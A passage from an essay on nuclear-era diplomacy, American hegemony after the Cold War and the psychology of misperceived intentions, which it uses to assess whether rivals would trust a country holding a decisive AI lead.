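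American officials also had little reason to make concessions for an agreement, since many expected their monopoly to last for years. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so four years after Hiroshima.

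The United States held the first of two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech. On 23 July Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, listed the tests for Truman along with continued bomb production, new long-range bombers, air bases across half the globe and $13 billion for the armed forces. He thought these made Americans look as if they were "only paying lip service to peace". He asked how it would look to Americans if Russia had the bomb, the bombers and bases within a thousand miles of their coast, and the United States did not. He criticised the policy in public that September, and Truman asked him to resign.

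Stalin had decided to refuse the American offer before the Bikini tests, but the tests made the offer harder to distinguish from a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe link the tests to rivalry between the American armed services, but a foreign government had no way to check that, and would hardly have felt safer if it had.

Inspection was the hardest obstacle. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil because outsiders might weaken the regime and would find the atomic plants. American and British advocates of preventive war gave him reason to fear the plants' discovery. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the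 Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's existence. The problem would have remained even if Baruch had been friendlier or Stalin less suspicious.

### Could a better offer have worked?

The United States could have improved its offer by stopping bomb production during the talks, which even the Acheson-Lilienthal report did not require, and by destroying bombs in step with Soviet disclosures. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, attacked the offer by asking why the Americans should go on producing bombs for most of the transition.

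A softer offer would have struggled to win approval in Washington. In December 1945 Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a version of the proposal to Moscow that left out key passages on the order of stages. Truman was angry, and Byrnes had to restore them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

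Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only very different circumstances would have produced an agreement. Their examples include a Soviet Union content with junior status, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equal military power on both sides. Their judgement is probably right, although historians know much less about the Soviet debate than about the American one.

The later talks partly test the idea that equality would have helped. In January 1952, more than two years after its first test, the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and "strict international control" take effect simultaneously, according to an American chronology reproduced by ICAAD. Moscow had dropped its demand that the Americans disarm first, perhaps because it had less to fear from a breakdown. It still wanted limits on what the controllers could do, and no agreement followed.

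Moscow was also strong enough to refuse the offer in 1946. Wallace warned Truman that if the Americans destroyed Russia's cities, the Red Army would promptly occupy all of continental Europe. The atomic monopoly gave the United States a large but not decisive advantage, so Stalin could turn down the offer and build a bomb. A country whose rival had a decisive AI advantage might be unable to refuse such an offer or develop a comparable AI of its own.

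### Atoms for Peace

A later, much smaller American offer did succeed. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. His speech led to the Atoms for Peace programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. The United States trained foreign scientists and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors and fuel, in return for a promise not to use them for weapons.

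Recipients got isotopes for medicine, research and the beginnings of a nuclear power industry, but not the bomb, any say over how the Americans used theirs, or an American commitment to have fewer. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from more than 100 weapons in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Eisenhower could deliver what he promised because it reduced the United States' military advantage so little.

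Amodei cites Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing AI's benefits. It shows that a leading power can share a technology widely while holding back its most dangerous use, but it is a weaker model for getting a rival to accept terms. Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to join as a donor and let it keep its bombs, whereas Amodei wants adversaries to give up competing before they receive the benefits.

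Sharing nuclear technology also gave some recipients more capability than the donors intended. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition worried about a similar outcome would probably share AI only through its own data centres, which would leave recipients vulnerable to a cut-off like Samsung's in June 2026.

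## How did Russia and China read American claims of benevolent hegemony after the Cold War?

The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. Some Americans soon argued that preserving their country's dominance would benefit everyone, an idea known as benevolent hegemony. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" revives this idea. Russia and China lived with American dominance for some thirty years, and their reactions are the best recent evidence of how rivals perceive such claims.

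### What Americans claimed

In February 1992 Pentagon officials drafted the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document on what the armed forces should prepare for. Their "first objective", according to extracts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), was to prevent the rise of a new rival as threatening as the Soviet Union had been. They wanted to keep any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union or Southwest Asia. They also hoped to convince potential competitors that they "need not aspire to a greater role" to protect their legitimate interests, according to Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*. But without a rival, the United States would also decide which interests were legitimate, much as Crowe had left Britain to decide which German ambitions were harmless.

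Somebody leaked the draft to the *New York Times*, whose reporter summed it up as "benevolent domination by one power", according to doc.surf's *Wolfowitz Doctrine*. A Pentagon spokesman answered that the United States only wanted to prevent "a hostile superpower", according to the newspaper's *Senior U.S. Officials Assail Lone-Superpower Policy*. A much-modified version leaked in May and calmed the uproar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lone Superpower* (1992). A Russian or Chinese official had good reason to trust the first version more, because its writers had not expected foreigners to read it. The National Security Archive (2008), a Washington research group, later published the declassified drafts and found that censors had removed half a dozen long passages the newspaper had already printed.

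The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), describes the draft as a blueprint for extending American supremacy while building an open, democratic order. The conservative writers William Kristol and Robert Kagan later argued publicly for the same combination in *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996). They wrote that America's role should be "benevolent global hegemony" and that it should preserve that role as far into the future as possible. When the Russian and Chinese presidents, Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin, denounced "hegemonism" that April, Kristol and Kagan advised Americans to take it as a compliment.

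In their 1996 essay "Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy", William Kristol and Robert Kagan proposed adding $60 billion to $80 billion to a US defence budget of about $260 billion, which already exceeded those of the next six powers combined. They thought a gap that size would prevent wars by showing countries like China and Iran that competing was futile, and they suggested that Washington adopt its own version of Britain's two-power standard. They also proposed a missile defence that could shield Los Angeles from Chinese nuclear threats during a crisis over Taiwan, and policies ultimately intended to change the regime in Beijing. China's rulers could conclude from this that American benevolence did not extend to them. The essay's evidence that others welcomed American power came mostly from Europe and Japan.

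Kristol and Kagan did not speak for any government, and other Americans attacked their idea of benevolent hegemony. FPRI's *Why Some Neo-Cons Are Wrong About U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) called it a crusade and said Ronald Reagan would not have endorsed it. In *Perils of and for Imperial America*, Maynes (1998) questioned how benevolent a hegemony could be if it required a massive increase in military spending.

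Kagan (1998), in *The Benevolent Empire*, replied by comparing the United States with the alternatives. He argued that it could have built an empire after 1945, but it rebuilt the European and Asian economies that later competed with it and risked nuclear attack to protect its allies. He attributed this to Americans' belief that their own safety and prosperity depended on other people's, not to selflessness, though he thought the results came close to generosity. He expected the world to like the same power less in the hands of France, China or Russia.

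The political scientist John Ikenberry relied less on American character. In *Getting Hegemony Right*, he argued that a backlash against American power was avoidable because the United States had built a "stakeholder" hegemony after the Second World War. In his account, alliances and international institutions give weaker states a say and make it harder for the strongest state to act alone. Other governments then don't have to trust American intentions, as long as the institutions still restrain Washington when it wants something they forbid.

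Kagan and Kristol argued in *The Present Danger* that such restraint would achieve little, because the opposition came from the "inescapable reality of American power" and would persist however modestly the United States behaved. They conceded that international norms mostly reflect American and West European principles, and that China and Russia would arrange the world quite differently if they could.

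### NATO, Kosovo and the embassy

Yeltsin and Jiang issued the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World* (1997) in Moscow on 23 April, as NATO was preparing to invite Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. They said that no country should "seek hegemony, engage in power politics or monopolize international affairs". They also expressed concern about the enlargement of military blocs and opposed interference in states' internal affairs. They didn't name the United States or accuse it of bad intentions. They objected to any country holding such a position, so evidence of American benevolence would not have answered their objection.

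NATO's supporters argued, correctly, that the new members had chosen to join, and Poland's main reason was its fear of Russia. But it was also true that an alliance to which Russia did not belong was moving towards Russia's border. Kagan later suggested that American power alarms people less because the United States is far away, according to the Cato Institute's critical review of his book *The World America Made*. But Crowe had thought sea power made Britain a neighbour of every coastal country, and NATO enlargement brought the United States closer to Russia by land as well.

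In March 1999, twelve days after the three countries joined, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. NATO governments said they were protecting the Albanians of Kosovo from Serbian forces. They acted without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China would have used their vetoes. This was a bad case for Ikenberry's argument, because NATO had given its own members a say but had bypassed the one institution where Russia and China could block it.

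On 7 May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington apologised and explained that its target planners had relied on outdated maps. Beijing rejected the explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. The explanation may well have been true, but the United States had spent years impressing other countries with the precision of its weapons, which made such a mistake harder to believe.

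### "Presents no threat"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, so that each could always retaliate against the other. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, he said that terrorists and rogue states were now the main danger.

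Putin's public *response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty* (2001) was mild. It called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had missiles able to get through missile defences. The same day, the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) welcomed Putin's statement and agreed that the withdrawal "presents no threat" to Russia.

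The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal* describes an interview in which Putin was less agreeable. He said Russia had been willing to amend the treaty but had received no specific proposals, only "insistent requests" that both countries withdraw. He also rejected Bush's reason for withdrawing, saying that neither terrorists nor rogue states had long-range strategic missiles or were likely to get them, so he evidently thought the missile shield had another purpose.

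In 2007 Putin said openly in Munich that the American missile shield did not work yet, but that if it ever did, it would completely neutralise the threat from Russia's nuclear forces and destroy the balance of power. This was consistent with his 2001 statement, which said only that Russia was safe for now with the missiles it had, and which the White House had mistaken for agreement when it was a weaker country's courtesy.

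### Munich

Between the two statements, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new Security Council resolution authorising it. Its main stated reason was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found none. Protests over disputed elections also brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, in what became known as the colour revolutions. Washington welcomed these as victories for democracy. Moscow knew that Western governments had funded some of the civic groups involved, and suspected that the revolutions were a technique for removing governments that might be used on Russia next.

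Putin (2007), in *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*, defined a unipolar world as one with "one master, one sovereign". He called it unacceptable and impossible, since no country had the resources to run it, and he thought it would ruin the master too. He argued that when the strongest state ignores international law, nobody can rely on the law for protection, so weaker states seek weapons of mass destruction. He preferred the Cold War peace, which rested on fear of mutual destruction and was fragile and frightening but "reliable enough". He therefore objected to American dominance because it would make Russia's safety depend on American self-control.

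Putin also accused the West of breaking its word on NATO. He quoted the alliance's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, as saying in May 1990 that NATO's readiness not to station an army outside German territory gave the Soviet Union a "firm security guarantee". Putin said the West had given its assurances after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved, but Wörner gave that speech a year earlier. Wörner was speaking during negotiations over Germany, and the resulting treaty restricted foreign troops only in the former East Germany. Western governments have good grounds for denying that they promised to admit no new members, but Russian officials have some grounds for feeling misled.

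A German questioner suggested that NATO's growth reflected the self-determination of democratic states. Putin accepted that every sovereign state may provide for its own security, but asked why this required military bases on Russia's borders. Human Rights Watch (2007) records that its director, Kenneth Roth, then asked whether Russia was itself becoming a "unipolar government" in which parliament, press and business had to follow one line. Putin answered by listing the parties in the Russian parliament, but said less about checks on his own power than he had about the lack of checks on Washington.

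In his Munich speech of February 2007, Putin also insisted that only the United Nations could make the use of force legitimate. Eighteen months later Russian troops invaded Georgia without UN approval, and in 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine. By Putin's own standard, Russia's neighbours had good reason to seek protection from it.

### From Libya to "US Hegemony and Its Perils"

The United States and its allies did go to the Security Council before intervening in Libya. In March 2011 Russia and China abstained, which let the Council authorise force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army. Barack Obama and the British and French leaders wrote that April that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, though they could not imagine Libya's future with him in power. NATO kept bombing until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him in October. NATO's defenders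 could argue that civilians would never have been safe under him. Russian and Chinese officials concluded that the West had used a limited permission to change a regime, and they cited Libya when they blocked resolutions on Syria.

On 4 February 2022 Putin and Xi issued the *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022), which opposed further enlargement of NATO. Twenty days later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China did not condemn the invasion, although their 1997 declaration had listed mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity first among the principles of a new international order.

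In May 2022 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not seek to block China from its role as a major power or to stop its economy growing. China's foreign ministry replied in *Reality Check* (2022) that he had used "carefully calibrated language" in an attempt at "full-blown containment and suppression". The ministry took his reassurance as evidence of bad faith. Since a hostile speech would also have confirmed its suspicions, no speech could have changed its mind. American actions might have, but Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China that October.

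China's foreign ministry gave its fullest account of American hegemony in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, published in February 2023, days before the first anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its chapters cover political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony, with titles such as "Looting and Exploitation". None discusses American benevolence. The timing suggests that the ministry wanted foreign readers to think about American wars instead of Russia's.

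Chinese scholars know the American argument well. In *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations* (2023), Zhao, a professor at Fudan University, quotes one of Kagan's books from a Chinese translation published ten years earlier and treats Kagan as a guide to how the United States intends to stay ahead.

### Why was there so little balancing?

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, expected other states to balance against overwhelming power by arming themselves or forming alliances. Kagan dismissed this in 1998 as a truism that American hegemony had disproved. He proposed looking at what governments spent. The Europeans were cutting their defence budgets while calling for a multipolar world, so he concluded that they wanted an "honorary" multipolarity, with equal status but none of the cost. He made an exception only for China.

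William Wohlforth, another political scientist, explained the lack of balancing differently in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the American lead was so large, and covered so many kinds of power, that opposing it was hopeless. Any Eurasian country that tried to catch up would also alarm its neighbours, who would turn to the distant United States for help.

The next decade largely bore him out. Russia and China formed no military alliance, and in 1997 they described their partnership as "not directed against third countries". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin accepted American bases in Central Asia. Many other countries chose the American side. Sixteen have joined NATO since 1999, most recently Finland and Sweden, which applied after Russia invaded Ukraine.

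But the absence of balancing is poor evidence that a rival believes in a hegemon's goodwill. Suppose a government resists another country's dominance only if the value it places on escaping, multiplied by its estimated chance of success, exceeds what it expects to lose by resisting. In the 1990s the American economy was growing almost twice as fast as the European Union's, as Ikenberry noted, and Russia's was shrinking, so a rival would have put its chance of success close to zero. A government that hated American dominance would have behaved much like one that was content with it.

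As *p* rose, the two could be told apart by what they did. At Munich, Putin said that India and China's combined economy was already larger than America's by purchasing power, and predicted that economic strength would inevitably become political influence. Russia and China modernised their armed forces in those years and became more willing to defy Washington. Poland, Japan and most other American allies did not move away as the balance shifted. Kagan was therefore largely right about the countries inside the American system. Waltz was right about the two large powers outside it, though his prediction took time to come true.

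China gained a great deal from trading in an American-led economy and had good reason not to disturb it. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, gives more weight to fear. In *The Long Game* (2021), he uses Communist Party texts to argue that after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, the party's leaders saw the United States as their main threat and kept a low profile because it was so much stronger. His reading needs some caution because he served a government that competed with China, but the texts he quotes were mostly meant for the party itself.

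### Fear or convenience?

Doshi's evidence suggests that the hostile reading was not just for foreign audiences, and there is similar evidence for Russia. William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote privately to his secretary of state in February 2008 that in more than two years of conversations he had met nobody, including Putin's sharpest liberal critics, who saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as anything but a direct challenge to Russia. He published the message in his memoir, *The Back Channel* (2019). Putin's critics had no reason to repeat the Kremlin's line to an American diplomat. But the message was about Ukraine, and it doesn't show that these critics also believed Putin's broader claims about American plans.

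The same reading was useful at home, because a government that blames foreign powers for protests does not have to ask why its citizens are protesting. Putin's complaint about a single master abroad also distracted from his own hold on power in Russia. In Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, issued in May 2026, the two governments declared that attempts by certain countries to impose their interests on the world had "utterly failed", a claim that flatters their supporters. A few lines later they warned that hegemonism was surging, which gives the two governments a reason to stay together.

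It is hard to tell whether the Russian and Chinese governments voiced these fears because they were sincere or because they were useful, since many were about losing power. Kristol and Kagan had openly recommended regime change in Beijing, and Washington had welcomed the colour revolutions, so both governments had grounds to think that American success might remove them from office. As with Amodei's bargain, their citizens could reasonably see that prospect as a benefit.

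### Disowning the old claim

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) blames "American foreign policy elites" for deciding after the Cold War that permanent domination of the world was good for the country, and calls that goal "undesirable and impossible". Putin described the unipolar world in almost the same words in 2007. The strategy also promises good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them, which answers a complaint Moscow and Beijing had made since 1997. Brookings' *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy* notes that the strategy drops the explicit focus on competition with major powers found in the strategies of Biden and of Trump's first term.

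The reasons given, however, are about the cost to Americans and have little to do with harm to other countries. The administration still wants the strongest economy, the most powerful armed forces, and American standards in AI that "drive the world forward". It claims preeminence in the Western Hemisphere, where it wants to push out foreign companies that build infrastructure and secure sole-source contracts from the countries that depend most on the United States. It also says that no adversary should be able to "hold America at risk", and plans a missile shield called the Golden Dome. Russia and China deter an American nuclear attack by holding America at risk. If the administration achieved its aim, it would have the advantage that Putin feared at Munich, even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

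A commentary that December in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, was unconvinced. It contrasted the rejection of permanent domination with the aim of keeping America the world's strongest and richest country. It also asked which "sophisticated enemy" the planned high-end weapons were for, since there was none in the Western Hemisphere, and concluded that it was Russia, China or both. The AI Action Plan's aim of global dominance, which the same administration had announced less than five months earlier, would have been a plainer contradiction.

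## Why do actors assume that their own good intentions are obvious?

In 1905 British officials could not understand why Germans feared the Royal Navy, and in 2001 the White House thought Russia had accepted that an American missile shield was harmless. In 1951 the British historian Herbert Butterfield offered an explanation for such mistakes that does not require anybody to be lying. A government feels its own fear of a rival and knows that it wants only safety from that rival, but the rival can judge it only by its weapons and words. Because the government cannot feel the rival's fear, it struggles to see why a country it means no harm should be nervous. Butterfield called this "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people with no common ruler would attack one another out of mistrust.

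Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, quotes Butterfield's conclusion that the other party "can never have the same assurance of your intentions that you have". Butterfield added that nobody can ever properly realise or remember this, which is too strong, because Thomas Sanderson realised it in 1907 when he described how the British Empire must look to a foreigner. But as Jervis notes, few other Englishmen came to share Sanderson's view.

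### How a defensive move becomes proof of aggression

The political scientist Robert Jervis listed fourteen hypotheses about the mistakes governments make when they judge one another's intentions. One is that actors who do not hide their intentions assume that others perceive those intentions accurately. Another is that actors tend to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, but when it does something threatening, they tend to blame its motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to them.

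Together, these habits can lead a peaceful government to mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive, and the rival then builds new missiles. An aggressive rival would build them nine times out of ten. If the government believes its own peacefulness is obvious, it will think that a peaceful rival has little reason to build them and would do so only one time in ten. The missiles should raise its estimate from 30 to 79 per cent. If the government instead recognises that a peaceful rival might be afraid of it, and that such a rival would build them seven times out of ten, its estimate should rise only to 36 per cent. The government reasons correctly from its assumptions in both cases, but in the first it wrongly assumes that it doesn't look frightening.

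If the government then arms itself in response, the rival can draw the same conclusion about it. Jervis discussed this spiral at length in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *Book Review Perception and Misperception International Politics New Edition*, on the Australian Army website The Cove, summarizes the book as saying that people do not ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until they face shocks or unpleasant choices.

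Careful planning can make the problem worse. Jervis thought people who spend a long time on a plan tend to believe its message will be clear, because they know what to look for. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly believed the other side could see them too. Neither could bomb as accurately as it thought, so both often sent messages they hadn't intended.

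Amodei's essays have the same weakness. An author who has worked hard to distinguish the Chinese Communist Party from the Chinese people could easily expect the distinction to reassure readers in Beijing. Jervis also thought that governments overestimate how centralised and coordinated their rivals are. A Chinese official might therefore take a company's policy paper, a chip rule and a presidential slogan as parts of one plan, even though the Americans behind them disagreed about whether to sell China chips.

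Jervis did not regard these mistakes as simply irrational, because evidence about another state's intentions usually supports several interpretations and nobody can make sense of it without relying on existing beliefs. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis saw no sign that Churchill had been more open-minded. Each made the evidence fit what he already thought. A leader therefore cannot rule out Butterfield's mistake just by reasoning carefully.

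### Hearing the tune in one's own head

Individuals make a similar mistake. *The illusion of transparency* (1998), by Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec, reports that people tend to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and feelings. In the first set of studies, students answered questions in front of one another, and some had to lie. The liars expected nearly half of the audience to catch them, but only about a quarter did, roughly what guessing would produce. In another study, people who tried to hide their disgust at unpleasant drinks also overestimated how many observers could tell. The psychologists think people start from their own vivid experience and adjust too little for the fact that others don't share it.

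A benevolent government, unlike a liar, wants others to understand its intentions. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that negotiators who were trying to conceal their preferences thought they had revealed more than they had. Experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners had understood them. A third study in the paper ruled out the simpler explanation that people assume others know whatever they themselves know.

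The experienced negotiators are the closest match to a government offering reassurance. A government that wrongly believes it has made its intentions clear has little reason to do more, and may take its rival's continued suspicion as bad faith. Governments also have more reason than negotiators in a study to suspect a trick, so the gap between what one side means and what the other understands is probably wider.

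Sacrificing resources to send a message does not always close this gap. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, ran three experiments in which players could do this to show that they would not give way, according to his profile in HKU's *Faculty members*. Players with more resolve were more likely to make the sacrifice, but their opponents did not back down as the senders expected. Quek's players were sending threats, while *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, by Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes, tested reassurance, using a standard model of how two well-meaning actors can build trust. Signals had the predicted effects, but players cooperated significantly less often than the model predicts, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other beforehand.

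The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described a related habit they called naive realism. People believe they see the world as it is, so they expect any reasonable person with the same facts to agree with them, and they conclude that anyone who still disagrees must be ignorant, irrational or biased. Ross and Ward illustrated this with an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, in which people tapped the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners, who couldn't hear the tune playing in the tappers' heads, recognised 3 out of 120. A government that thinks its good intentions are just as obvious will tend to suspect that a rival who denies them is only pretending not to see them.

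In five studies published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges questioned 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians about the motives for aggression. Participants thought their own side fought more out of love for its own people than out of hatred for the other side, and that their opponents fought more out of hatred than love. Israelis who showed more of this bias also tended to have beliefs and intentions that make a conflict harder to settle.

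The last study had a more hopeful result. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately, so some of it comes from a lack of effort. But the researchers could reward accuracy because they had asked members of both parties about their motives and could check the guesses against the answers. A government can't check its guesses about a rival's motives so easily, and if it underestimates the rival's hostility, it may endanger its own security.

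### Does it help to imagine the rival's view?

If leaders' good intentions are obvious only to themselves, they might do better to imagine how others see them. The US Army taught a version of this until 2020, in which students filled in a grid with four boxes: how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) explains that each side tends to see itself as benevolent, transparent and rational, and assumes that its good intentions will be obvious. Similarly, after visiting the Soviet Union, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner wrote in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was curiously similar to the American picture of them.

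In a 2024 study, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether imagining the other side's view calms people. They ran matching survey experiments on the public in the United States and China, and encouraged some respondents to take the other country's perspective. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and these were stronger in China. Taking the other side's perspective often made respondents favour escalation. The effect depended on what they already believed about the adversary, and the same action could lead some respondents to choose a tougher response and others a softer one.

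Understanding a rival better can give people more reason to worry. An American who imagines being a Chinese official who is convinced that the United States intends to contain China may conclude that the official will arm as fast as possible. Perspective-taking can also make people notice how far the two countries' goals conflict, and Quek's profile suggests that it backfires when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals.

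Being good at seeing what another person sees may not help either. Abbe describes an experiment in which students moved objects around a grid on the instructions of a partner who could not see all the objects. Of the American students, 65 per cent asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, whereas only one Chinese student did, and only once. A similar study found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the cultural difference is uncertain. Even if it is real, it did not prevent the security-dilemma thinking that Kertzer's team found in Chinese respondents.

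People may also try to understand another person's fear and fail. Landau-Wells (2024) ran a survey experiment on 839 people in the United States for *Effort versus accuracy*. She asked half of them whether and why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and had them rate nine kinds of harm, from physical injury to financial loss. The other half guessed the answers of people worried about the issue. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly gave, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

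Those who thought the issue was just as dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who thought it was less than moderately dangerous gave guesses that fell within the range less often than random answers, although their misses were closer to it. They were evidently trying, but had the wrong idea of what worried people feared. Thinking first about worried people's emotions did not help, and sharing their politics mattered less than sharing their sense of danger.

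Landau-Wells chose a setting without rivalry or deception, so governments would probably find the task harder. Her result suggests that many advocates of a democratic AI lead could be poor judges of why it frightens others, because they are confident it would be safe for everyone. Reading widely about China might not correct this, because they would still have to feel that an American lead could be dangerous.

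Reminders do not seem to help much either. Quek and Mark Bell surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts noticeably reduced perceptions of threat. The last is close to Butterfield's point, so telling people about the mistake he described may do little to correct it.

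In the JOP blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, the political scientists Casler and Groves write that there is surprisingly little evidence for the optimism about empathy in foreign policy that President Joe Biden reportedly shared. Their experiments suggest that empathy can increase support for international cooperation, but, according to Landau-Wells, only among Americans with certain partisan leanings. Abbe still thinks that security officials need to take a rival's perspective, but she recommends that they also actively seek information that could prove their assumptions wrong, because imagination alone tends to reproduce what they already believe.

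### Able Archer and Reagan's surprise

Each autumn, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer to rehearse releasing nuclear weapons. The November 1983 exercise came at a tense time. That March, Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced plans for a missile shield. In September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was also about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Since 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been ordering its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, according to a later American review, the Soviet air force put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

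A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody had any such intention, and he wondered what they had that anyone would want. He had noticed their fear, but because he knew he did not want to attack, he could explain it only as paranoia and thought that reassuring them might settle the matter. In his 1990 memoir, he recalled his surprise at learning that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of America. He had always felt that Americans' deeds made their good character clear to anyone.

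Reagan's tone changed soon afterwards. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Soviet and American families shared, and he later negotiated arms reductions with Mikhail Gorbachev. Able Archer was probably only one reason for the change, because that autumn he had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and heard a briefing on American nuclear war plans.

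Experts disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and were largely spreading alarm for political effect. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, disagreed in a 1990 review, which the government released in 2015. The board thought the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that the story of a near-war was a myth.

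The KGB's search for warning signs is also ambiguous evidence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, often without believing them. The sceptics probably have the better case about that week, since historians have found no clear evidence that the Soviet leadership expected an attack. But a government that spends years looking for signs of a surprise attack thinks one is possible, and Reagan was surprised that anyone thought that of the United States.

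In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, a former official in Barack Obama's Pentagon recommends that policymakers develop "security dilemma sensibility", a scholarly concept that includes understanding "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking" a rival's fear. By that definition, Reagan had only half of this sensibility in November 1983, because he recognized the Soviets' fear in his diary but treated it as something wrong with them.

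### When misperception is not the problem

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, whereas governments have intelligence agencies and specialists to correct a leader's impressions. Jervis himself warned against applying individual psychology to states without great care. Kertzer tested parts of this objection by comparing 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between them. In separate experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish policies, and that more diverse groups did no better. Groups also made higher initial estimates of an adversary's resolve and revised them less when new information arrived. Committees are therefore unlikely to remove such errors, though nobody has tested heads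 of government during a real crisis.

Power may make leaders worse judges of threats. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy describes experiments in the United States and China in which respondents who imagined leading a powerful country saw a neighbour that was acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening than those who imagined leading a weaker country did. Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition, which tends to exaggerate threats. The respondents were reacting to an imaginary country, so the result may not fully apply to real governments, though he also draws on evidence from Russian elites and Cold War documents. If he is right, a decisive AI advantage might make its holder more suspicious of weaker countries. It could then be harder for the holder to keep a promise to treat those countries well, at a time when they would be least able to defend themselves.

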